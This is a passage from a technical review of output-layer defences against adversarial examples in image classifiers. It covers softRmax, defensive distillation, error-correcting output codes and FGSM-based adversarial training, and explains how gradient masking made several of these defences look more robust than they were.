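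Both networks resisted FGSM on MNIST far better than in the original paper, where the softmax network's accuracy fell to 0.41% at the same perturbation budget of 0.3. Ingendaa does not establish why, but he standardised the pixels and notes that Wang and Loog's published code does too. If the budget applies to standardised values, 0.3 changes a pixel's brightness by only about 0.09.

On CIFAR-10, softRmax remained more accurate than softmax under both gradient attacks, but increasing the number of BIM steps from 10 to 50 halved its accuracy, and it is unclear how much further it would have fallen with more steps. The transferred attack was also more effective than the white-box attack against softRmax, but not against softmax. Ingendaa concedes that the black-box results fail the original paper's test for the absence of obfuscation, but still rules obfuscation out because softRmax remained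 well ahead of softmax after 50 steps of BIM. This is weaker evidence than the transfer result, because BIM uses the softRmax loss, whose gradients may be obfuscated, and the transferred attack does not.

Two further attacks looked for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. DeepFool treats the network as locally linear and steps to the nearest boundary. It works on the raw outputs and so bypasses softRmax. On MNIST, it needed changes with an average length of 19.3% of the image's own length for softRmax and 15.3% for softmax. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 8.0% and 1.6%. The Boundary Attack uses only predicted labels and needed at least 45,000 steps per image. On 500 MNIST images, it found smaller changes than DeepFool had, but this time softmax required the larger change, at 13.2% compared with 10.4% for softRmax. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the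 two functions were about level.

A successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, so the smaller of the two attacks' distances is the better estimate. By that estimate, the boundary on MNIST is slightly closer under softRmax than under softmax, contrary to the margin argument. The five-fold gap on CIFAR-10 could be real, but the Boundary Attack never finished on those images, and DeepFool overshoots wherever the outputs are flat.

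Ingendaa concludes that softRmax suits situations where white-box robustness matters, and leaves black-box robustness open, but a white-box attacker can run black-box attacks too.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation keeps softmax but changes the scale of its inputs. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) first train a network, dividing every logit by a temperature $T$, such as 100, before the softmax. They then label the training images with this network's probabilities and train a second network of the same design on those labels, at the same temperature. For deployment, they set the temperature back to 1.

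On one network, distillation reduced the success rate of an attack that alters a few pixels from 95% to under 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to distillation shrinking the gradients the attacker uses by a factor of 10³⁰. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) found that distillation also weakened FGSM. On a nine-layer MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, FGSM succeeded on 88.03% of the images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at a temperature of 100.

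In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a network trained at a temperature of 100 learns much larger logits to compensate for the division by 100. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the division is removed after training, the gaps between the logits are so large that the gradient rounds to zero.

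Repairing the attack took little more than dividing the logits by $T$ again inside it. The repaired attack made the network output the attacker's chosen wrong digit on 96.4% of the images, changing about 36 pixels in each. Against an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and needed to change 45 pixels.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by the same pair, introduced the stronger attacks usually named after them. These attacks use the logits instead of the probabilities, and they succeeded on every image. Under the max norm, the average change needed on MNIST was 0.18 for the distilled network and 0.16 for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.023 and 0.013, a proportionally larger difference, though both changes are small.

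Dividing the logits by $T$ restored the gradient and made the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues work again, but FGSM still failed. Carlini and Wagner write that they can't explain why. A tester who fixed only the rounding and then reran FGSM would still have called the network robust.

Targeting a wrong class avoids the rounding problem without any other fix. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) used a temperature of 30 to distill a network that distinguishes between two digits. Most images kept their predicted labels under untargeted FGSM but not under targeted FGSM. With only two classes, both versions would take the same step in exact arithmetic. They differ on a computer because the coefficients of the untargeted loss are nearly zero when the network is confident, while those of the targeted loss are close to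 +1 for the correct class and −1 for the target. The targeted step therefore follows the logit difference almost exactly.

Distillation protects only against attacks that raise the training loss, although Katzir and Elovici describe it as complete protection against untargeted attacks. An attacker who doesn't care which mistake the network makes can still target each wrong class in turn, or transfer examples from an undistilled network.

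They also found that the second network is unnecessary. Training one network at a high temperature and deploying it at temperature 1 gave about the same accuracy and resistance on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the effect comes from the temperature. Rescaling the logits of a trained network doesn't move its decision boundary. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" from high training temperatures against gradient-based untargeted attacks. Distillation also stopped these attacks, so the result is little evidence of how the network would fare against an attack that uses the logit difference.

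### Saturating activations on the logits

Katzir and Elovici argue that no defence can remove the gradient of a targeted attack without making the network unable to learn, since training relies on the same gradient. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) try to avoid this dilemma by using one function for training and another for deployment. They pass each logit through a sigmoid or a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and apply softmax to the results. During training they first divide the logits by a temperature, and in deployment they omit this division.

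By the chain rule, the tanh multiplies the gradient through each logit by

$$1 - \tanh^2(z_k)$$

Suppose the temperature is 20 and training has brought the correct class to $\tanh(z/20) = 0.99$. The logit is then about 53. Without the division, tanh(53) is so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1, and the factor is zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the factor is zero for any logit above about 9 or below about −9. It doesn't depend on the attacker's target class, so targeted attacks lose their gradient too.

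Tuna and colleagues attacked four networks on CIFAR-10. The last three used a temperature of 50. The table gives the share of correctly classified images on which each attack succeeded. The first three attacks had a budget of 6/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attack had a comparable limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length.

| Attack | Ordinary | Distilled | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
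| FGSM | 80.58% | 13.85% | 4.04% | 1.70% |
| BIM | 96.75% | 15.11% | 3.07% | 1.14% |
| Targeted BIM | 68.16% | 73.07% | 0.60% | 0.29% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 3.08% | 1.75% |

Clean accuracy was 83.95% for the ordinary network, 82.37% with the sigmoid and 80.15% with the tanh.

At half the budget, FGSM succeeded on 4.07% of the images against the sigmoid network, so doubling the permitted change did not help the attacker, which is a reason to doubt the reported robustness. The failure of the Carlini–Wagner attack is also weaker evidence than it looks. That attack is designed to bypass the softmax, but here it probably treated the tanh or sigmoid outputs as the logits, in which case its gradient still passed through the saturated function.

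Tuna and colleagues state that they want to mask the gradient, and they assume an attacker who knows every weight but uses the model "as it is". A real attacker could modify the model. Both functions always increase with their input, so the largest logit still marks the predicted class, and the attacker can remove the function and increase the logit difference directly. Putting the temperature back would also work, because it restores the function whose gradient trained the network. Tuna and colleagues mention that Square Attack can break defences that mask gradients, but they ran neither that attack nor a transferred one.

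The design therefore stops an attacker who runs a standard gradient attack on the deployed model without modifying the model. It also hinders searches that rely on the model's probabilities, which barely change while the logits stay saturated. It offers no known protection against an attacker who edits the last layer, trains a substitute model or searches using only predicted labels. Training could provide some protection if it also moved the decision boundary further from the images, but Tuna and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

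## Sigmoid outputs and error-correcting codes

Tuna and colleagues put sigmoids between the logits and a softmax. Sigmoids can also replace the softmax, giving each class its own probability. Error-correcting codes change the output layer further by dropping the rule that each class has one output.

### One sigmoid per class

In a 2014 test by Goodfellow and colleagues, independent sigmoids reduced a maxout network's rate of confident errors on Gaussian noise, but only to 68%. The researchers also trained a maxout network that made no such errors, but a single gradient-sign step applied to the noise still fooled it. Resisting random inputs therefore didn't protect the network against slightly altered random inputs, and it is even weaker evidence of robustness to altered digits.

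In 2019, Verma and Swami argued in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* that sigmoids should also help under attack. Their sigmoid network passes each logit through a sigmoid and divides the results by their sum. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5, a wrong class has −5, and an attacker raises the wrong logit to 10 but leaves the correct one unchanged. Softmax gives the wrong class a probability of 0.993. The two sigmoids are 0.9933 and 0.99995, so after the division the wrong class gets only 0.502. To produce a confident mistake, the attacker must lower the correct logit as well as raise the wrong one.

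The predicted class is wrong in both cases, though. A sigmoid always rises with its input, so the class with the largest logit is still the prediction, and the argument concerns only the network's confidence. Consistent with this, accuracy on MNIST under PGD at a budget of 0.3 was 9.3% with sigmoids and 8.2% with softmax. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, it was 6.0% with sigmoids and 7.0% with softmax. The sigmoids did make a difference on images of random pixels. On MNIST, the share of these images for which no class reached a probability of 0.9 rose from 27.0% with softmax to 68.4% with sigmoids.

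### A codeword for each class

An ordinary classifier with ten classes learns to output a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the other nine, which is called one-hot coding. An output code instead gives each class a longer or more varied pattern of bits, called a codeword, which the network learns to reproduce. Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri popularised such codes in machine learning in the 1990s to improve ordinary accuracy.

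The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ. If every pair of codewords in a code differs in at least $d$ positions, a decoder that picks the nearest codeword can correct up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ flipped bits. Any two one-hot codewords differ in two positions, so one-hot coding corrects no flipped bits.

A result called Plotkin's bound limits how far apart the codewords can be. For $M$ classes and $N$ bits,

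$$d \le \left\lfloor \frac{N}{2}\cdot\frac{M}{M-1} \right\rfloor$$

With ten classes and 16 bits, the expression inside the brackets is 8.89, so the minimum distance between codewords can be at most 8. Verma and Swami reach this limit by using the first ten rows of a 16 × 16 Hadamard matrix as codewords. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. The resulting code can correct up to three flipped bits.

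The guarantee comes from communications engineering, where noise flips bits at random. An attacker instead targets the bits in which the correct codeword differs from a wrong one. Verma and Swami acknowledge this difference but consider the analogy useful. The guarantee still holds against an attacker who can flip at most three bits, but the code does not limit how many bits a small change to the image can flip.

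### Decoding a noisy output

The network of Verma and Swami produces $N$ logits and passes each through a tanh, which gives $N$ numbers between −1 and 1. Write $\sigma$ for this list of numbers and $C_k$ for the codeword of class $k$. The decoder multiplies them position by position and adds up the products to get a correlation, $\rho_k = \sigma \cdot C_k$. It sets negative correlations to zero and divides by the sum:

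$$p_k = \frac{\max(\rho_k, 0)}{\sum_i \max(\rho_i, 0)}$$

In an example with four digits, each digit's codeword is a different row of a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix. For an image of an 8, the network produces the noisy output (0.9, −0.2, −0.8, −0.7), in which the second number should be positive.

| Class | Codeword | Correlation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | + + + + | 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.7 = −0.8 | 0 |
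| 5 | + − + − | 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 8 | + + − − | 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | + − − + | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 1.2 | 0.27 |

The decoder picks the 8. Rounding the output to (+, −, −, −) first would have left the 5, the 8 and the 9 tied, each one bit away. Correlation breaks the tie because the wrong bit has the smallest magnitude.

A codeword is a prototype in a space with one dimension per bit. All codewords made of +1s and −1s are the same distance from the origin, so the codeword that correlates most with the output is also the nearest to it. For the same reason, the largest output of a radial prediction layer belongs to the nearest prototype.

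### A zero gradient without rounding

For an image of class $y$, the cross-entropy loss under this decoder is

$$L = \ln \frac{\sum_k \max(\rho_k,0)}{\rho_y}$$

A wrong class with a negative correlation contributes nothing to this loss or its gradient, so the 3 in the example has no effect on the attack. If the output for the 8 had instead been (0.6, 0.9, −0.9, −0.9), the correlation of the 8 would be 3.3 and that of every other class −0.3, so the probability of the 8 would be exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0. The loss would stay at 0 for all nearby outputs, so the gradient would be zero even in exact arithmetic, and FGSM would return the image unchanged. With ten classes, this requires nine negative correlations at once, which should be much rarer, but even one removes a wrong class from the gradient.

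An attacker who follows the gradient of the loss can also waste effort on bits that don't affect the decision. For the noisy output in the table, the attacker would raise the first bit, although all four codewords have the same value there. Raising it adds the same amount to every correlation, which brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. The difference between two correlations avoids both problems. For the 9 and the 8, it is $2(\sigma_4 - \sigma_2)$, which involves only the two bits that differ between these digits, and its gradient with respect to $\sigma$ never vanishes.

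The gradient still passes through the tanh, whose slope rounds to zero for large logits, as with the saturating activations described earlier. An attack that uses the logits before the tanh avoids this problem.

### Separating the causes

In addition to using sigmoids and the code, Verma and Swami replace the single 16-output network with four separate networks that each produce four of the bits. They expect errors in bits from separate networks to coincide less often, and correlated errors defeat a code because several bits flip together. Their tables allow a comparison of these changes under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

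| Output | Networks | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 99.18% | 8.2% | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| Sigmoids, one-hot | 1 | 99.33% | 9.3% | 86.5% | 6.0% |
| 16-bit code | 1 | 99.31% | 42.1% | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| Sigmoids, one-hot | 2 | 99.33% | 38.2% | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| 16-bit code | 4 | 99.48% | 92.9% | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit code | 4 | 99.51% | 89.8% | 89.1% | 57.4% |

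On CIFAR-10, adding the code to a single sigmoid network raised accuracy under PGD by 3.9 points, and splitting the one-hot outputs between networks raised it by 4.0. Doing both raised it by 45.5, so most of the gain comes from the combination. This follows from Verma and Swami's explanation, since a code can correct errors only if they don't all occur together. The comparison is imperfect because the one-hot outputs were split between two networks and the code between four. A one-hot version with four or five networks would have shown how much the number of networks matters.

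In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that averaging many networks did little to defend against FGSM. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, an ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1%, compared with 89.4% for a single network. But those twelve networks all learned the same task, whereas each network in a code ensemble learns its own groupings of the classes.

Verma and Swami also offer a geometric reason for the gain. If the logits are equally sensitive to the image in both designs, which they say they observed on several datasets, then a longer path between classes in logit space requires a larger change to the image. Suppose every logit has the same magnitude, $a$. The boundary between two one-hot classes is then $\sqrt{2}\,a$ away, because the attacker has to bring two logits to zero. With the 16-bit code, bringing all eight differing logits to zero always reaches the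 boundary, so the boundary is at most $\sqrt{8}\,a$ away. By this argument the code could at best double the margin.

The reported results looked stronger than that. A well-known network trained on PGD examples was 92.5% accurate on MNIST and 47.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the same attack. Neither ensemble was trained on adversarial examples, yet the 16-bit ensemble beat that network on both datasets, though only narrowly on MNIST, and the 32-bit ensemble beat it only on CIFAR-10.

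Some figures in the same tables suggest that the attacks were weak. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally has no fixed limit on perturbation size, and it had succeeded on every image in its designers' tests. Here it left 54% of the MNIST images correctly classified on the ordinary softmax network and 100% on the 16-bit ensemble, where PGD left fewer despite its perturbation limit. The softmax network has no error-correcting code to explain the attack's failure, so the attack's settings were probably too weak to test either network properly.

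### One curve and two conclusions

Verma and Swami considered gradient masking. They plotted accuracy under PGD against the perturbation budget and called its rapid fall towards zero as the budget grows "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness. They also noted that the MNIST curve drops sharply, as it should, around a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

Tramèr and colleagues read the same plot as a sign of masking. Accuracy falls where it should, but it is still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, even though turning every image grey would limit any classifier to about 10%. The plot is based on 200 images, so the sampling error on 40% is about ±7 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

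They found the cause in the program. Each network's outputs went through a sigmoid, and the program then combined them, took a logarithm and applied a softmax. The cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. Mathematically, the exponential in the softmax cancels the first logarithm, so those two steps only divide each combined score by the sum of the scores. But the whole computation is numerically very unstable, and the gradient backpropagated through it can be useless.

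Tramèr's group set out to test an accuracy figure of 57%, which matches the 32-bit ensemble. They removed the final sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the logit difference. This gave the attack a usable gradient and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 20% at a budget of 0.031, a drop of more than 37 points. They then searched more thoroughly by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, running each attack from five random starts, and counting a success at any of the 100 steps instead of only at the last. Accuracy fell to under 5%.

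Removing the sigmoids can change the prediction of a model that uses a code, so it needs more care here than in the design of Tuna and colleagues, where each class had its own logit and the removal left the ranking of the classes unchanged. Suppose two codewords differ in four bits, and the logits for these bits, counted as positive when they favour the first class, are 10, −1, −1 and −1. Their sum is 7, which favours the first class. After a tanh they are about 1, −0.76, −0.76 and −0.76, and their sum of −1.28 favours the second. An attack that succeeds on the raw logits may therefore fail on the complete model, so the tester has to check every altered image there.

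### How much larger the changes have to be

An accuracy under 5% at one perturbation budget does not show whether the code moved the decision boundary at all. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, because they searched for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong class.

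They first adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to compare correlations instead of logits. They then designed an attack that works on the bits themselves. For a target class with codeword bits $t_i$, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2 - \lambda\,\min\big(\min_i\, 2\,t_i z_i,\; c\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of bit $i$ before the tanh. The product $t_i z_i$ is positive when the bit agrees with the target codeword, and the inner minimum selects the bit that agrees least. The attack therefore works on that bit until another agrees less. This suits a design with separate networks, where one bit can change while the others barely change. The number $c$ sets how strongly the bits must agree before the attack stops trying to increase their agreement, and a search over $\lambda$ balances success against the size of the change to the input.

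Zhang and colleagues gave every bit its own branch of a VGG-16 network. They used 16 bits for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 32 bits for a 32-class set of German traffic signs. They attacked 300 test images from each dataset, with one randomly chosen target per image. The table compares their attack on the code with the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on a softmax network, both at the strongest settings they tried. Perturbation sizes are root-mean-square changes per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, converted from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios.

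| Images | Code: success | Code: size | Softmax: success | Softmax: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 0.012 | 100% | 0.010 |
| Traffic signs | 93.3% | 0.011 | 81.5% | 0.007 |
| MNIST | 72.3% | 0.076 | 78% | 0.054 |

Before rounding, the changes that fooled the code were about 20% larger on CIFAR-10, 50% larger on the traffic signs and 40% larger on MNIST. This suggests a small real gain, less than the doubling possible under the geometric argument. The estimate is rough because different attacks produced the two sets of figures, and the averages leave out the images on which an attack failed. On MNIST, neither attack came close to fooling the network on every image.

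The number of steps had a large effect. With 100 steps in each round of the search, the attack on the CIFAR-10 code succeeded on 69.3% of images, compared with 98.6% with 2,000 steps and more rounds. On MNIST, the weakest attack fooled even the softmax network on only 1.5% of images. The adapted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on at most 42.3% of the traffic signs, so a tester who relied on it would have overestimated the longer code's robustness.

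The branches in this re-test shared their first six layers, while Verma and Swami describe networks that share no parameters. Shared layers could make the bits easier to flip together and so affect the result, but Tramèr and colleagues had already studied the original program and reached a similar conclusion.

### Low confidence as a defence

Verma and Swami also claimed that their ensembles often give adversarial examples a low probability, so a system could recognise and reject them. This holds for an attack that stops as soon as the label changes. In CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang and colleagues, such examples had an average probability of 0.546 for the wrong class, compared with 0.908 for the correct class on clean images.

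Raising $c$ to 5 lifted the probability of the wrong class to 0.993, higher than the classifier's confidence on clean images. The attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 82.7%, and its changes to the images grew by about 43%. No confidence threshold could reject these images without also rejecting most clean ones.

The same experiment bears on whether it would help to accept an input only if every bit agrees with the chosen codeword, a question that Tramèr's group leaves as an exercise. Zhang and colleagues counted an example as successful only if it reached the margin $c$. At $c = 5$, every logit must be at least 2.5 in the target's direction, so all 16 bits agree with the wrong codeword at a strength of at least 0.987. A rule requiring all bits to agree would therefore have accepted every successful example.

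### Attacks without the weights

Mahmood and colleagues' black-box study of nine defences included the output codes. Their attacker sees only the defence's labels, trains a substitute network on them as described earlier, and attacks the substitute with a momentum version of BIM. The attacker's strength depends on how much of the original training set it has: 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of it.

On CIFAR-10, the codes did worse than an undefended network against every attacker except the one with 1% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, they did better by an average of 6.82 percentage points. Masking can't have distorted these figures as it did the original ones, because the attack never uses the defence's gradient. If the ensemble had been as hard to fool as its PGD score suggested, it should have clearly beaten the undefended network on CIFAR-10. Any protection from a poor match between the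 substitute and the defence would have raised its score.

### Squared error and codeword targets

A network can also learn to output its codewords by minimizing squared error, which for an image of class $y$ is the squared distance between the outputs and $C_y$. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions and Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, combined squared-error training with codewords from a random codebook.

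Random codewords are less well separated than Hadamard rows of the same length. Two random 16-bit codewords differ in eight positions on average, but ten classes form 45 pairs, and the closest pair typically differs in only three or four. Longer codewords reduce this problem.

For the attacker, squared error is like the centre loss because neither has a term for the wrong classes. This can push FGSM in the wrong direction, especially when the outputs are unbounded, because an output can then overshoot its target. Suppose a bit should be +1 and the network outputs 1.1. Raising the output further increases the squared error, so the attack makes that bit more strongly correct, as it did with the two prototypes.

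With a tanh, no output can pass +1 or −1, so increasing the loss always means pushing every bit towards the opposite value. With a Hadamard code, this doesn't help the attack on half of the bits, because the codewords for the correct class and a given wrong class differ only in the other half. The tanh also makes the gradient shrink faster as an output approaches its target. If an output is 0.001 short of its target, the error contributes a factor of 0.002 and the slope of the tanh another 0.002, so the gradient through that logit is only about 0.000004.

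In both cases, the tester should repeat the attack but minimise the squared distance to each wrong codeword, which is how Tramèr's group broke the centre loss. If the outputs use a tanh, the attack should instead push the logits towards the signs of the wrong codeword.

### Scores for sets of classes

The random-set network in Manchingal's 2025 thesis scores sets of classes as well as single classes. For CIFAR-10, it scores the ten single classes and 20 of the 1,013 possible larger sets. A set's score, called its belief, expresses how strongly the evidence supports the correct class being in that set.

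To predict a single class, the network first converts beliefs into masses by subtracting the masses of each set's smaller subsets from its belief. Suppose the beliefs are 0.5 for cat, 0.2 for dog, 0.1 for ship and 0.9 for the set of cat and dog. The set's own mass is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is evidence for "cat or dog" that doesn't favour either. The network divides this mass equally between the two classes, which gives pignistic probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for ship. It predicts the class with the highest probability.

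This design is close to an output code. If an image certainly shows a cat, every set that contains "cat" has a belief of 1 and every other set has a belief of 0, so each class has a target pattern of 30 bits. Two classes differ in the two bits for the single classes and in one further bit for each set that contains only one of them. The distance between two classes therefore depends on how the sets group them, whereas a Hadamard code separates every pair equally. A set that groups cats with dogs has the same bit for both, so it adds nothing to the distance between two classes that are already easy to confuse.

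This network's accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 stayed near 60% as the budget grew from 0.005 to 0.05, which is one of the warning signs. FGSM can produce a plateau on an ordinary network too, but an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy fell to about 4% on the same images, so the plateau needs an explanation specific to the new design.

Manchingal's explanation, that the loss and gradient are zero for many confident predictions, also narrows down which loss the attack could have used. The difference between two class scores is far from zero when a network is confident, so the attack must have increased a different loss that vanishes on confident correct predictions. Cross-entropy does this, whether computed from the set scores or from the final class probabilities.

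If images with a zero gradient make up about 60% of the test set, the attack fooled the network on nearly every image it could alter. The network may therefore be no more robust than the ordinary one, although the unaltered images could still lie far from the decision boundary.

Counting the zero gradients would show how much of the 60% is untested. Zhang and colleagues' attack could then be applied almost unchanged, using the target class's pattern of sets as the codeword and the scores before any squashing function. A transfer test would be even quicker, because Manchingal had already trained and attacked an ordinary network on the same images, and the resulting adversarial examples need only one forward pass through the random-set network.

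## Training on the attack, with and without a changed output layer

The designers of most of the output layers above trained them on unaltered images and hoped that robustness would follow. In adversarial training, the designer usually keeps the softmax and attacks the network throughout training, so that it learns the correct labels of the attacked images. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, write this as two nested problems:

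$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

The inner problem is to find the most damaging change to each image, and the outer problem is to choose weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low under that change. An attack such as FGSM or PGD approximates the solution to the inner problem. It may miss the worst change, so this training does not guarantee that the network has no adversarial examples left.

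### The 2014 objective

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner problem and averaged the loss on each clean image with the loss on its altered version:

$$\tilde L(x,y) = \tfrac12\, L(x,y) + \tfrac12\, L\big(x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\; y\big)$$

The weight of one half was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other. The program recomputes the gradient with the network's current weights at every training step, so each attack targets the latest version of the network.

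On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84% in the first experiment, and a larger network later averaged 0.78% over five runs.

Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection against FGSM. When Goodfellow and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel during training, the error rate under FGSM was still 86.2%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, as in the worked example with 784 pixels, so few of the training images were difficult for the network.

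The error under the best attack is higher than 17.9%. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM examples made on the original network, a slightly higher rate than for examples made on the trained network itself, which is one of the warning signs described earlier. It was also still confident in its mistakes, with an average confidence of 81.4%.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is the best attack, and the effect of training on it can be worked out exactly. The attack lowers the signed score $ys$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so the loss on an attacked image is

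$$\ln\big(1+e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - ys}\big)$$

(The 2014 paper also multiplies the $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ term by $y$, which would make the attack help the classifier on one of the two classes and is presumably a slip.)

Image C in the earlier table of margins had a signed score of 1.6, and the absolute weights summed to 20. At a budget of 0.1, the attack lowers the score to −0.4 and raises the loss from 0.184 to 0.913. In ordinary training, doubling the weights and the constant $b$ would cut the clean loss to 0.040 without moving the decision boundary. Under attack, the same doubling turns −0.4 into −0.8 and raises the loss to 1.171. Training can bring the loss on this attacked image close to zero only by moving the boundary further from the image. Wang and Loog wanted softRmax to move the boundary in this way, but adversarial training does so with an ordinary output layer.

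### Label leaking

FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. In the linear classifier for 3s and 7s, every 3 receives the pattern $-\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ and every 7 receives the opposite pattern. A more flexible network trained on such images can learn to recognise the pattern instead of the digit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found this problem when they trained ImageNet networks on single-step adversarial examples, and called it label leaking.

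A network trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation, and it then classifies FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. A competent attack would never raise accuracy, since the attacker could leave the images unchanged. One remedy is to compute the training perturbations from the network's own predictions instead of the correct labels, so that they add no information about the label beyond what the network already gets from the image. Multi-step attacks are less prone to the problem because their perturbations are less predictable.

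### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with FGSM can also learn to resist that attack's single step while having no defence against attacks that take several smaller steps, such as PGD. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, often sets in within a single epoch (one pass through the training images). Accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, and clean accuracy barely changes, so someone who monitors only clean and FGSM accuracy would think training was going well.

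Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trained an 18-layer convolutional network, PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in several ways. They usually trained with a budget of 8/255 and tested each network at other budgets. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent; the methods in the middle rows are explained below.

| Training method | FGSM, 3/255 | PGD, 3/255 | FGSM, 5/255 | PGD, 5/255 | FGSM, 9/255 | PGD, 9/255 |
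|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 38.17 | 0.19 | 91.33 | 0.04 | 58.07 | 0.04 |
| FGSM with random start | 72.47 | 71.76 | 64.77 | 62.72 | 49.29 | 41.89 |
| Gradient alignment | 72.02 | 71.61 | 63.84 | 61.64 | 49.74 | 42.04 |
| SORA | 69.41 | 68.97 | 63.95 | 62.72 | 51.78 | 43.97 |
| Ten-step PGD | 70.87 | 70.50 | 64.14 | 63.10 | 50.86 | 45.94 |

At 5/255, the network trained with plain FGSM has by far the highest accuracy under FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD is by far the lowest and the only one too low to be useful. Adding a random start to training lowers accuracy by 27 points under FGSM and raises it by almost 63 under PGD.

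Even without PGD, a full accuracy curve would have revealed the problem, because the accuracy of the network trained with plain FGSM rises from 38.17% at 3/255 to 91.33% at 5/255. Under the earlier rule, which counts an image as wrong once an attack with a smaller budget has fooled the network, accuracy at 5/255 is at most 38.17%.

Teymourian and colleagues call the underlying pattern epsilon overfitting. The training loss depends only on the point where the FGSM step ends (and, in the 2014 version, on the clean image), so training doesn't keep the loss low in between. In an overfitted network, the loss peaks a short distance from the image and falls again by the end of the step. FGSM jumps over this peak, but PGD can stop on it. Some training examples then have a lower loss than the images they came from, and training on them distorts the loss further.

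### Random starts

Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter proposed in 2020 to begin each training attack at a random point. Teymourian and colleagues describe the procedure for a budget of 8/255:

1. Add a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at this new point.
3. Move each pixel by 10/255 along the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip the total change to the budget, and the pixel to its valid range.
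5. Train on the result.

Suppose the gradient at a pixel is positive. If the random amount was −5/255, the step takes the total change to +5/255. If it was +3/255, the step takes the total to +13/255, which clipping reduces to +8/255. The end points therefore vary in size and direction, so the network can't lower its loss by adapting to a single fixed step.

Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion offered a different explanation, that random starts work because they make the perturbations smaller on average. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the average change in this procedure is about 6.9/255, compared with 8/255 in plain FGSM. But Teymourian and colleagues point to a later variant, N-FGSM, which also avoids the collapse on CIFAR-10. It adds random amounts of up to twice the budget, takes a step of 8/255 and doesn't clip the total to the budget. Its average change is 10/255, larger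 than in plain FGSM, so smaller perturbations can't be the whole explanation.

Random starts make the collapse less likely but don't rule it out. Teymourian and colleagues found that the original version still collapsed in most of the dataset and network combinations they tested. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), N-FGSM reached 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, about one percentage point below ten-step PGD training. At 32/255, its accuracy was zero, while PGD training kept 4.13%.

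### Gradient alignment

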